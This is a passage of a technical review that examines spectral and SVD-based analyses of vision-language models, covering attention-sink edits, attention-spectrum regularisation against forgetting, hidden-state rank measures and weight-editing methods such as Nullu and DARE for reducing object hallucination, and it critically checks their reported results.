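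Song and Yoo tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3-2B and NVILA-8B. Their largest gains are upper bounds, because they chose the best layer separately for every benchmark. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, InternVL3-2B went from 47.6 to 73.5 this way. A stricter test on LLaVA-1.5-7B fixed the layer in advance:

| Benchmark | Unedited | Best layer for each benchmark | Layer 24 | Layer 24, random patches |
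|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 44.0 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 43.1 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 57.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.0 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 72.7 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| ScienceQA | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| MMVP (pairs of similar images) | 35.6 | 37.8 | 35.7 | 35.2 |

The gains on TextVQA and GQA with LLaVA-1.5-7B are large and disappear when the marked patches are random, so the choice of region matters. The gains were smaller with one fixed layer in each of four model families, at 1.6 points on TextVQA and 2.6 on GQA, so LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to be a favourable case.

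It is less clear that the method works by counteracting sinks. Song and Yoo chose layer 24 because both sink measures were lowest there, but if sinks were the main obstacle, the edit should help most where they are strongest. The regions that ignore the question also fit this explanation poorly, since they make the model favour the same patches whatever the prompt. Yet on GQA, the vision transformer's regions raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 61.7 to 65.5, compared with 62.7 for CLIP's, so a pattern that doesn't depend on the prompt can evidently be useful if it covers the right patches.

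The model may depend on the fixed patterns in its early layers. Applying SAGE to two very early layers of LLaVA-1.5 gave an average TextVQA accuracy of 19%, compared with about 62% for pairs of middle or late layers. A low-rank block is therefore not a fault in itself. To find out what a sink does, researchers would have to remove the leading singular pair from the scores and measure how the answers change, which this study doesn't do.

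### A Fourier spectrum of the same block

Zhao and colleagues use the text-to-image block to reduce forgetting, the tendency of a VLM to get worse at earlier tasks as it learns new ones. Their method, Attention-Spectrum Regularization, penalises changes in the "spectrum" of the attention that the model uses for each skill, such as counting or reading.

This spectrum is the power $|\hat A(u,v)|^2$ of a two-dimensional Fourier transform, not a set of singular values. The method averages the rows of $B$ over the question's informative words, arranges the result as a map $A(x,y)$ on the image's grid, and computes the transform $\hat A(u,v)$, which splits the map into waves of different widths and orientations. The smaller the patches of attention, the more of the power is in narrow waves.

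The singular values and the Fourier spectrum capture different information. Rearranging the patches leaves the singular values of $B$ unchanged but generally alters the Fourier spectrum. The Fourier spectrum is computed from the average over words, so it doesn't reflect the differences between words that the SVD measures. For example, the average row of the spread block is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). A block in which all three words had that row would have the same Fourier spectrum but only rank one.

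For each skill, the method stores the mean and variance of a few summary numbers:

- how power is distributed over widths;
- how it is distributed over orientations;
- the position and height of the highest peak.

Later training adds a penalty when attention for that skill moves away from the stored values, so the model needs no old images or questions. However, the peak as defined is uninformative because it is the same for every map. Each map is non-negative and sums to one, and the zero-frequency component is that sum, so the maximum power is always 1 and always occurs at zero frequency.

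Zhao and colleagues prove that shifting the attention map, with wrap-around at the edges, doesn't change its power spectrum. The model can therefore attend to a new place in a new image without being penalized. But the penalty also doesn't change when attention moves from the right object to a wrong one of the same size and shape.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after it learned ten question types from the VQA v2 dataset, one after another. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on earlier question types as training continues.

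| Training | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one task at a time | 44.1 | 18.3 |
| Best earlier method (CL-MoE) | 51.2 | 3.8 |
| Full method without the spectral penalty | 50.1 | 4.3 |
| Raw attention maps in place of the spectrum | 50.8 | 3.7 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 2.4 |
| All tasks together | 55.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning remains without the spectral penalty. That version, which still has a term that keeps image–text similarities close to those of the original model, scores 50.1. The penalty adds 1.9 points, of which matching the raw attention maps would provide 0.7. On CoIN, a benchmark of varied instructions, the full method scored 61.4, compared with 60.3 for the best earlier method.

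Zhao and colleagues also report higher scores with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (54.2) and InternVL3-8B (53.6) on VQA v2. They report no results for other training methods on these models, so the higher scores could come from the method, the stronger models, or both.

### Hidden states and complicated images

Researchers can decompose the hidden states of the image tokens, the text tokens or both together. In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked whether complicated images spread the image tokens over more directions. They generated 8,220 pictures, each with 1 to 200 coloured shapes on a white background, and ran them through Molmo, an open generative VLM. They also used 1,000 photographs from COCO.

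At each layer, they computed the effective rank, stable rank, and participation ratio of the image-token matrix. Their participation ratio, $(\sum\sigma_i)^2/\sum\sigma_i^2$, differs from the one in Decoder-as-a-Probe. For the 2 × 2 matrix from the first section, it is 1.6 instead of 1.22. All three measures rose through most of the model and fell near the end. Pictures with more shapes had higher values. The number of different colours and shapes had a weaker effect, and the number of different sizes had none.

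The white background may partly explain this. A picture with one shape consists mostly of blank patches, which produce similar tokens and a low rank. Adding shapes replaces blank patches with varied ones, which would raise the rank even if the model did not represent the scene in a more complicated way. The correlations were weaker for photographs, which rarely have blank backgrounds.

Molmo also places the image before the text. If its image tokens can't attend to later text, their spectrum is the same for every question about a picture, so it can reflect the picture's complexity but not the question's difficulty.

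Hannan and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by removing image tokens at random. With 99% of the tokens removed, Molmo could still detect whether certain colours or shapes were present. Its accuracy at counting shapes halved when they removed half of the tokens, and was close to zero when they removed 75%. Yet small networks, each trained on the tokens at a single position, could predict the count from nearly every position. The researchers suggest that the information is widely available but the model learns to read it from particular tokens. The model may instead count by adding up evidence across tokens, in which case removing half of them would remove half of the evidence.

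They then fine-tuned Molmo on descriptions of spatial relations and on tasks that require it to locate an object. To see how the two modalities relate, they compared the top right singular vector of each modality's tokens with that of all the tokens together:

$$\text{alignment}_m=v_m\cdot v_{\text{all}}$$

Fine-tuning mainly turned the leading text direction towards the shared one and left the leading image direction almost unchanged. In most layers, the top five text directions also reconstructed more of the combined matrix than the top five image directions. Hannan and colleagues conclude that task adaptation depends more on the text and projection layers than on the vision encoder.

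The training settings make this outcome more likely, because the vision encoder's learning rate was 25 times lower than the language model's. The measure also has weaknesses. It uses uncentred vectors, so the leading vector may mostly describe the average token, and the sign of the alignment has no meaning. Comparing centred subspaces of several dimensions, with equal learning rates, would give a clearer answer.

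### What attention and feed-forward layers add

Xi and colleagues use the spectrum of the hidden states to compare the work of attention blocks with that of feed-forward networks. Let $X$ be the hidden states of $S$ tokens, each a vector of width $D$, and let $X'$ be the states after one block has added its output. Their measure of new information is the Representation Information Discrepancy (RID):

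$$\text{RID}=\frac{|\text{eRank}(X')-\text{eRank}(X)|}{\min(S,D)}+\frac{\lVert(I-P_{\text{token}})X'\rVert_F+\lVert X'(I-P_{\text{feature}})\rVert_F}{2\,\lVert X'\rVert_F}$$

Here eRank is the effective rank. $P_{\text{token}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the left singular vectors of $X$, and $P_{\text{feature}}$ does the same for the right singular vectors. The first fraction measures the change in effective rank, and the second measures how much of $X'$ lies outside the directions present in $X$. RID can range from 0 to 2.

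Their other measure, Mixing Information Gain (MixIG), starts from the cosine similarities between tokens. It turns each token's similarities into weights $p_{tj}$ that add up to one, and averages the entropy of these weights over the tokens:

$$p_{tj}=\frac{1+\cos(x_t,x_j)}{\sum_k\big(1+\cos(x_t,x_k)\big)},\qquad E(X)=-\frac1S\sum_{t,j}p_{tj}\ln p_{tj}$$

MixIG is $E(X')-E(X)$. A positive value means that each token's similarities have become more even.

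They applied both measures to 15 VLMs from the Qwen, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT families. For comparison, they replaced the attention output with random noise in one version, and the learned query, key and value weights with random ones in another.

| Update | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Noise instead of the attention output | 0.61 | −0.80 |
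| Random query, key and value weights | 0.44 | −0.50 |

Turning the rotary position encoding on or off changes RID by 0.062, which is about as little as attention adds. Xi and colleagues conclude that attention rearranges information within existing directions while feed-forward networks add new ones. The noise controls support part of this conclusion. The noise has the same mean and spread as the real attention output, so small output alone can't explain attention's low RID.

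For feed-forward networks, RID still depends on the size of the update. The part of $X'$ outside the old directions comes entirely from the update, but RID divides it by the size of the whole state, so a larger update with the same mix of old and new directions gets a higher score. Dividing by the size of the update instead would show whether feed-forward updates have a larger share in new directions or are just larger overall.

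RID also depends on how one counts directions. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so a typical input has far fewer tokens than dimensions. If the $S$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, its left singular vectors span the whole $S$-dimensional token space. $P_{\text{token}}$ is then the identity matrix, so the token term is zero for any update, even random noise. Only the feature term can detect a new direction, so the second fraction can't exceed 0.5.

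Treating tiny singular values as zero avoids this, but the result then depends on the cut-off. For example, suppose an update adds (0, 1, 0) to the second of two tokens, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0). If both singular values of $X$ count, the update adds no new direction and the second fraction is 0, but with a cut-off of 0.01 the fraction is 0.71. Xi and colleagues define rank as the number of singular values above zero but give no numerical cut-off.

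MixIG has a different problem, which is that tokens can become more similar without exchanging information. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an entropy of 0. Adding the constant vector (0, 10) to both passes no information between them, but it makes them nearly parallel and raises the entropy to 0.69, almost the maximum for two tokens.

The published MixIG values also can't be plain averages over layers. Each block starts from the state the previous block left, so the MixIG values for all blocks add up to the final entropy minus the initial entropy. That sum can't exceed $\ln S$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, but average gains of 0.61 and 0.02 per layer would add up to 17.6 in a 28-layer model. The −0.80 for noise is just as puzzling, since even 600 tokens at right angles to each other have an entropy within 0.001 of the maximum. Xi and colleagues call the values "aggregated"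 without explaining how, so they may be totals or rescaled figures. Their signs and order may still be informative, but 0.61 can't be interpreted as an amount of mixing.

### Replacing attention scores with noise

If attention only rearranges information, the exact arrangement may matter less. Xi and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the decoder's attention scores with random Gaussian numbers. They also tried attention maps from the image encoder and a simple measure of how detailed each patch is, with similar results. The table gives accuracy before and after the random replacement. MMMU contains questions from academic subjects, and VMC-Bench combines 20 datasets as multiple-choice questions.

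| Model | Layers with noise | Heads with noise in those layers | POPE | MMMU | VMC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 30% | 86.54 → 87.51 | 51.77 → 51.76 | 74.34 → 74.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 60% | 74.38 → 75.02 | 34.12 → 35.23 | 48.71 → 50.70 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 30% | 86.21 → 87.28 | 41.51 → 40.99 | 66.79 → 67.80 |

Surprisingly, random scores do no harm here. The result for Qwen is the most impressive because it covers every layer except the first, but even there the noise is applied to only about 29% of the decoder's heads. The share is about 11% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 8% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

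The selection of heads also matters. Xi and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer by how much attention they give to tokens outside the image, and replaced a band in the middle of the ranking. Qwen's band runs from the 30th to the 60th percentile, so it leaves out both the heads that focus most on text and the 40% that focus most on the image. Replacing the band from the 60th to the 90th percentile instead gave 74.06 on VMC-Bench, still close to the original. Replacing all the heads in the chosen layers was worse for every model:

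| Model | Original | Noise in selected heads | Noise in all heads of the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 74.34 | 74.76 | 70.98 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.71 | 50.70 | 47.05 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.79 | 67.80 | 30.14 |

LLaVA-OneVision loses more than half of its accuracy even though only its last seven layers receive noise. Several Qwen-based models trained for reasoning also collapse. Orsta-7B scores 60% with noise in the middle band but 9% with noise in all heads. These reasoning models may do badly because they write out long chains of reasoning, in which noise can cause a mistake at many more points.

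Early layers are more sensitive than late ones. Adding noise to the usual share of heads in layers 2–7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its VMC-Bench score to 36.34, and doing the same in the first seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision lowered its score to 52.05. SAGE's poor results in very early layers are consistent with this. Xi and colleagues used VMC-Bench to choose both layers and heads, so the small improvements on that benchmark partly reflect the selection. VMC-Bench also includes questions from MMMU, so the MMMU results aren't fully independent of VMC-Bench.

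A more basic problem is that the paper doesn't specify which token pairs receive the noise. The version that uses the image encoder's attention maps can only supply scores between patches, so the noise may also have replaced only those scores. The text-to-image block would then be intact, and the experiment would show that patches don't need to exchange much information inside the decoder. This would be unsurprising, since they have already exchanged information in the image encoder.

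A head with random scores also still adds a blurred summary of the image to the attending token, which may be enough to answer many questions. If the noise has a variance of 1, the softmax gives a weighted average that draws on roughly 210 of 576 patches. Replacing the head's output with its average over many images, as Gandelsman and colleagues did in CLIP, would be a stricter test.

Xi and colleagues also argue that VLMs often direct attention to the wrong places. They linked two patches whenever at least 10% of one patch's attention went to the other, and measured the share of links that touched the object in a POPE question. The share was 13.1% for 100 correct answers and 4.2% for 100 incorrect ones. Small objects could explain some of this difference, because they are harder to recognise and cover fewer patches. Questions about absent objects also complicate the comparison, since the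 image has no relevant region for a link to touch.

The benchmarks limit what the noise test can establish. POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is present, and Hannan and colleagues found that models can still answer similar questions about shapes and colours after losing nearly all image tokens, but can no longer count reliably. When Song and Yoo directed one layer's attention to random patches, the TextVQA score fell by only 0.9 points, which fits the claim that much of that attention is replaceable. But directing the same layer's attention to relevant patches raised the score by 10.6 points, so the choice of patches can greatly affect performance even when the model's own attention pattern contributes little.

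## Removing low-rank directions linked to hallucinated objects

The spectra in the previous section came from the hidden states of individual inputs. Researchers can also run two versions of an input through the model and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. An SVD of many such differences gives the directions that best separate the two versions. Researchers use these directions to reduce object hallucination, in which a model names objects that aren't in the image. For example, when LLaVA-1.5 described a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress, it added a dining table, a bowl and a clock.

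In *Nullu* (December 2024), Yang, Zheng and colleagues look for directions that separate accurate descriptions from hallucinated ones, then delete those directions from part of the model. At least five methods from 2026 use variations of this approach.

All six papers use the CHAIR benchmark, in which a model describes photographs from COCO and a program checks the objects in each description against the photograph's labels. The CHAIR figures below are the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object, so lower is better. Most also use POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions, half about objects in the photograph and half about absent ones.

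### How Nullu works

1. Take a set of images, each with an accurate caption and an altered one. The pairs come from an earlier dataset, LURE, for which GPT-3.5 replaced real objects with plausible but absent ones.
2. Run the model on each image with each caption. At every layer to be edited, average the hidden states over the tokens, which gives $\bar h_n^{\text{true}}$ and $\bar h_n^{\text{false}}$ for pair $n$.
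3. Stack the differences $\bar h_n^{\text{false}}-\bar h_n^{\text{true}}$ as the rows of a matrix $E$ and take its SVD.
4. Keep the $k$ right singular vectors with the largest singular values, and project the weights $W$ of the layer's feed-forward network away from them:

$$E=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^\top v_i,\qquad W'=\Big(I-\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i^\top v_i\Big)W$$

Multiplying an input $x$ by $W'$ is the same as subtracting $\sum_i(x\cdot v_i)\,v_i$ from $x$ and then multiplying by the original $W$. This subtraction is called a null-space projection, because any input that lies entirely along the chosen directions $v_i$ now gives zero.

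Suppose the hidden states have three dimensions, and two pairs of captions give the differences (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1). The singular values are √50 ≈ 7.07 and √2 ≈ 1.41, and the right singular vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With $k=1$, the projection is

$$I-v_1^\top v_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48&0\\-0.48&0.36&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A token at (2, 1, 3) has a component of 2 along $v_1$, so the edited network processes it as (0.8, −0.6, 3). A token at (5, 5, 3) differs from the first only along $v_1$, so the edited network processes both identically. If $v_1$ represented "there is a table", the network would lose this information for real tables as well as hallucinated ones.

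The residual stream still contains the deleted directions, because attention heads and earlier layers also write to it. Yang and colleagues remove the directions from the feed-forward network's input, while some later methods remove them from its output, or from both.

Yang and colleagues edit the second half of the decoder's layers. They use $k=4$ for LLaVA-1.5, $k=8$ for MiniGPT-4, and 16 or 32 for mPLUG-Owl2, depending on the benchmark. They found these values by trial and error and have no theory for choosing them. The edited weights replace the old ones, so the model runs at its original speed.

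### Nullu's results

On LLaVA-1.5, Nullu reduced the CHAIR score from 20.4% to 15.2%. Part of this reduction comes from Nullu's use of beam search, which keeps several candidate captions at each step and gave 19.5% on its own. The remaining 4.3 points correspond to about 21 of the 500 captions in a run.

The result is also sensitive to $k$. With $k=2$ the figure was 20.2%, which is no improvement, and with $k=8$ and $k=16$ it was 17.8% and 17.2%. If the leading directions were the most responsible for hallucination, removing the first two should have helped. The reported result comes from the best setting in this search, so it is probably a little optimistic.

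The effect on LLaVA-1.5 is smaller on POPE, where average accuracy over the three question sets rose by 0.9 points. The model also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (87.1%, down from 89.4%), so part of the change is a greater tendency to answer "no". This tendency explains much of MiniGPT-4's large gain in accuracy, from 64.3% to 77.2% on randomly chosen objects. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" to about 83% of the questions before the edit and about 51% after. In mPLUG-Owl2, however, accuracy and recall both rose by about 1.5 points, so the edit doesn't always work by making a model answer "no" more often.

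### Editing some layers and weights more than others

In *HIME*, Akl, Khamis and colleagues (2026) argue that a full projection in every layer damages useful knowledge. In one of their examples, Nullu removes a hallucinated chair from a caption but also removes a real bed. HIME gives each layer a weight $c$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the full projection with $I-c\sum_i v_i^\top v_i$. With $c=0.5$, the token at (2, 1, 3) becomes (1.4, 0.2, 3).

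To decide how strongly to edit each layer, Akl and colleagues compare its attention under the true and altered captions. They make a histogram of all the attention weights for each caption and measure how much the two differ. They take a small difference to mean that the layer confuses the captions, so they edit it more strongly. But a histogram records only the sizes of the attention weights, not which tokens receive them, so it could stay the same if a word's attention moved from a cup to a chair.

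Zhu, Fang and colleagues (April 2026) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* that the plain difference between the hidden states of truthful and altered captions mixes hallucination with ordinary meaning. Their method, MPD, therefore removes the 2,500 leading directions of the truthful captions from the altered captions' hidden states and treats what remains as hallucination. It then projects only the 6,000 weight vectors in each layer that align best with the remainder.

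The first step has two problems. First, the published formula uses left singular vectors, which describe patterns across captions, not directions in the hidden states. With 500 captions, one of the sample sizes tested, those vectors would normally span all 500 dimensions and leave no remainder, so the experiments presumably used a different formula. Second, a hallucinated chair probably activates much the same directions as a real one. Zhu and colleagues prove that MPD estimates hallucination more accurately than subtraction does, but they define hallucination as the part outside the truthful directions, so the proof doesn't cover this overlap.

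### Contrasting images instead of captions

*VCE* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the same prompt with a clean image and a noisy copy, instead of using altered captions. The theory is that a model relies on language priors when the image is unclear. The method averages the differences in hidden states, giving more weight to tokens whose logits change a lot, then applies the same SVD and projection as Nullu.

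VCE's results are very close to Nullu's. Both papers report LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR figures for four layer ranges and four values of $k$, and the two methods differ by at most 0.3 points in all eight settings. This could mean that noisy images and altered captions lead to the same subspace, but Huang and colleagues don't compare the two subspaces or include Nullu in their tables. The close agreement is surprising because the spread between Nullu's own runs was 0.6 points, so an independent replication would be useful.

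### Estimating the subspace during generation

Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HulluEdit*, leave the weights alone and edit the last layer's hidden state $h$ as the model writes each token. They need no caption pairs. An SVD of the image tokens' states at an earlier layer, weighted by similarity to $h$, gives eight "visual evidence" directions. A second SVD, of recent text tokens with those eight directions removed, gives five "prior" directions. This splits $h$ into a visual part $h_U$, a prior part $h_P$ and a remainder $h_R$, and the edit shrinks the last two:

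$$h'=h_U+\frac{h_P}{1+\lambda_n+\lambda_p}+\frac{h_R}{1+\lambda_n}$$

The strength $\lambda_n$ grows as the visual part's share of $h$ falls, and $\lambda_p$ grows with the prior part's share. When both equal 1, the edit keeps all of $h_U$, a third of $h_P$ and half of $h_R$. A gate skips the edit when the visual share is high and the prior share is low.

Lin and colleagues prove that the edit leaves the visual part, which consists of eight directions, unchanged. This protects all the visual information only if those directions capture all of it, and they evidently don't. On the MME benchmark, the edited LLaVA-1.5 got better at judging position and colour, but its counting score fell from 118 to 105. Lin and colleagues suggest that information about number may lie outside those directions.

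The method reduces hallucination only with the gate, which limits when the non-visual directions are shrunk. The full method lowered the CHAIR figure from the unedited model's 20.4% to 13.0%, but shrinking those directions at every token raised it to 22.9%.

### Supplied text and free writing

Nullu finds its directions by running the model on supplied captions (teacher forcing). Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, question whether these directions still apply when the model generates its own text, where each word depends on the words it has already generated.

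The correct word usually remained among the model's top five candidates even when the model was given a hallucinated caption. For hallucinations that LLaVA-1.5 had produced itself, editing with directions from supplied text barely changed the gap between the logits of the false word and the correct one in most cases, so the false word would usually still have the higher logit. Nullu also reduced attention to image tokens by an average of 7.5% in the edited layers, so it doesn't seem to work by increasing attention to the image.

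Their own method, DARE, combines three subspaces. One is Nullu's. The second comes from how the hidden state changes from token to token just before the model names an absent object in a freely written caption. The third comes from running the same text with photographs that do and don't contain a certain object. DARE removes the first two subspaces from the feed-forward networks' output and the third from the attention output. The table shows how the combinations affected LLaVA-1.5.

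| Subspaces removed | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| Supplied text (Nullu) | 20.5 |
| Free writing | 17.6 |
| Image pairs | 17.8 |
| Free writing and image pairs | 15.6 |
| All three | 14.9 |

Supplied text is the weakest source of directions here, and adding it to the other two improves the score by only 0.6 points, well within the spread between runs. This supports the criticism of Nullu. It is less clear that the free-writing directions are specific to hallucination. Lee and colleagues don't compare them with the changes that occur before the model names a *real* object, so the leading directions could represent being about to name something, whether or not it is in the image.

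### How large are the effects?

The next table shows each method's main results before and after editing. The POPE figures, except VCE's, are accuracy on randomly chosen objects. Nullu's result on Qwen3-VL comes from Lee and colleagues. A dash means the main experiments don't include the test.

| Method | MiniGPT-4, CHAIR | mPLUG-Owl2, CHAIR | LLaVA-1.5, POPE | Qwen3-VL-8B, CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
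| Nullu | 32.4 → 21.4 | 22.9 → 15.6 | 88.98 → 89.45 | 36.4 → 34.8 |
| HIME | 32.4 → 16.8 | 22.9 → 15.4 | – | 8.4 → 6.0 |
| VCE | 30.4 → 21.7 | 20.1 → 15.3 | 79.18 → 79.67 | – |
| HulluEdit | 32.4 → 23.6 | 22.9 → 13.6 | 87.8 → 90.4 | – |
| MPD | 32.4 → 19.4 | 22.9 → 14.0 | 87.98 → 89.31 | – |
| DARE | 35.9 → 22.6 | 25.0 → 16.8 | 79.53 → 89.74 | 36.4 → 33.2 |

Editing reduces CHAIR scores substantially for the older models. On LLaVA-1.5, the scores after editing range from 12.8% for MPD to 15.4% for VCE. HIME's headline figure, a 61.8% average reduction on CHAIR across three models, can't be an ordinary average. The reductions for the two models in the table are 48% and 33%, so the third would have to exceed 100%.

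VCE improves on POPE by only 0.49 points, or about 15 answers if the test used the customary 3,000 questions. The figures don't seem to come from ordinary POPE. With an accuracy of 79.18% and a precision of 92.67%, the usual F1 score would be about 75, but Huang and colleagues report 91.13. That matches OPOPE, a variant that checks captions for the listed objects and uses an F-score weighted heavily towards precision. Yang and colleagues' OPOPE results for Nullu are almost the same, with accuracy rising from 79.14% to 79.52%. Their unedited model varied by 0.89 points between runs.

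DARE reports a ten-point gain on POPE, but its unedited score is eight or nine points below what three of the other papers report for the same model. In DARE's tests, Nullu scored 88.73, only one point less than DARE. Unedited scores vary even more for MiniGPT-4, whose accuracy on randomly chosen objects is 57.3% in Zhu and colleagues' paper, 64.3% in Yang and colleagues' and 72.8% in Lee and colleagues'. It is therefore much safer to compare scores within a paper than between papers.

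The effects are smaller on newer models. Lee and colleagues found that Nullu reduced the rate of hallucinated captions by 16% in LLaVA-1.5 but by only 4% in Qwen3-VL-8B, relative to each model's original rate. DARE reduced it by 39% and 9%, respectively. Reductions were similarly modest on two sizes of Gemma 3. HIME achieved a larger relative reduction on Qwen3-VL-8B, but from a starting rate of 8.4%, compared with 36.4% in Lee and colleagues' tests, so the two papers must have tested the model quite differently. HIME also lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 9.81 to 8.89. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 both date from 2025, and none of these experiments covers a newer model family.

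### Do the edited models say less?

A model can improve on CHAIR by mentioning fewer objects, because the benchmark doesn't penalise omissions. Yang and colleagues' OPOPE results suggest that Nullu doesn't improve its score this way. With Nullu, the share of listed real objects that the captions mentioned fell only from 64.1% to 63.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and rose slightly in the other two models, compared with the unedited models without beam search. GPT-4V also rated the edited models' descriptions as more detailed.

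Zhu and colleagues got less favourable results for Nullu on AMBER, which measures both hallucination and coverage (the share of an image's labelled objects that a description mentions). In MiniGPT-4, Nullu lowered coverage from 65.2% to 57.7% and raised the hallucination rate from 69.2% to 70.1%. In LLaVA-1.5, it lowered coverage by 1.5 points and the hallucination rate by only 0.1 points. A competitor ran these tests, but they raise the possibility that Nullu's settings suit CHAIR in particular.

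MPD did better on AMBER, cutting MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate to 45.7% with a coverage of 63.2%. But the claim in its title, "without performance degradation", doesn't fully hold. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, MPD lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 2.26 to 1.57, even though Zhu and colleagues describe MPD's scores as the highest for every model. HIME's descriptions were more detailed than Nullu's but slightly less detailed than the unedited model's.

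### Would other directions work as well?

The main experiments in the six papers don't include the random-direction control from the earlier checklist. Yang and colleagues use random vectors only for a measurement. They took 100 images on which Nullu had removed a hallucination and subtracted the edited model's hidden states from the original's. The differences had about ten times as large a component in Nullu's subspace as random vectors did. This is circular, because the edit removes that subspace, so the differences should lie partly in it. Even so, only 7–15% of their squared length lies in that subspace.

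The control matters because removing very different subspaces reduces hallucination in each case. The result for DARE's image pairs is the most puzzling. Both photographs in a pair have the same text, so the leading directions should carry the evidence for whether the object is there. Removing them should increase hallucination, yet it lowered the CHAIR figure from 24.3% to 17.8%. Perhaps removing almost any prominent direction from these layers makes captions more conservative. A fair test would make an edit of the same size but remove directions unrelated to hallucination, such as the leading differences between two accurate captions of the same image.

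### What does the low rank show?

Yang and colleagues describe the difference between truthful and hallucinated states as low-rank because a small $k$ worked best. They don't report the spectrum of $E$, so this result is evidence only about the edit. The best $k$ for mPLUG-Owl2 was up to eight times as large as for LLaVA-1.5. MPD doesn't limit the rank of what it removes. After setting aside 2,500 truthful directions, it could delete as many as 1,596 of LLaVA-1.5's 4,096 dimensions from the selected weights, and it got a lower CHAIR score than Nullu.

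Even a steep spectrum could have a trivial cause, because Nullu doesn't subtract the average difference before the SVD. Anything that all the altered captions share can therefore dominate the first direction. Suppose there are 1,000 differences in 4,096 dimensions, each the sum of a shared shift of length 1 and an individual part of length 3 in a random direction. The shift accounts for only 10% of the squared length, but its singular value is about 32, while the next largest is about 4.5. The shift might reflect a mismatch between text and image, but it might also reflect how GPT-3.5 rewrites captions.

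The directions seem to reflect language habits. When Yang and colleagues multiplied the singular vectors by LLaVA-1.5's unembedding matrix, the top words included "left", "background", "nearby", "position" and "another". The published list has hardly any objects apart from "tables" and "floor". Many of the same words became more frequent when LLaVA-1.5 described distorted images, and less frequent after the edit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the subspace resembles the language model's prior, its expectation of what usually comes next in a caption. They published only the words they considered most representative, so the full lists may show this pattern less clearly.

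This reading would also explain why Nullu reduces hallucination without changing the gap between the false word and the correct one. Captions often go wrong in sentences such as "another chair is nearby", which the model adds after describing the main subject. If the edit makes such sentences less likely, the model less often reaches the point of choosing between a false object and a real one. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple first test would be to count these sentences in captions before and after the edit and check whether the hallucinations disappear along with them.

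There is some evidence that the directions don't depend on one language model's style. When Zhu and colleagues rebuilt their caption pairs with GPT-5.1, MPD's CHAIR score on LLaVA-1.5 changed only from 12.8% to 12.6%. But GPT-5.1 followed the same instructions, so it made the same kind of alterations. A stronger test would be to find directions from captions with invented objects and check whether removing those directions also reduces errors about colour, number or position, which GPT-3.5's substitutions weren't designed to produce.
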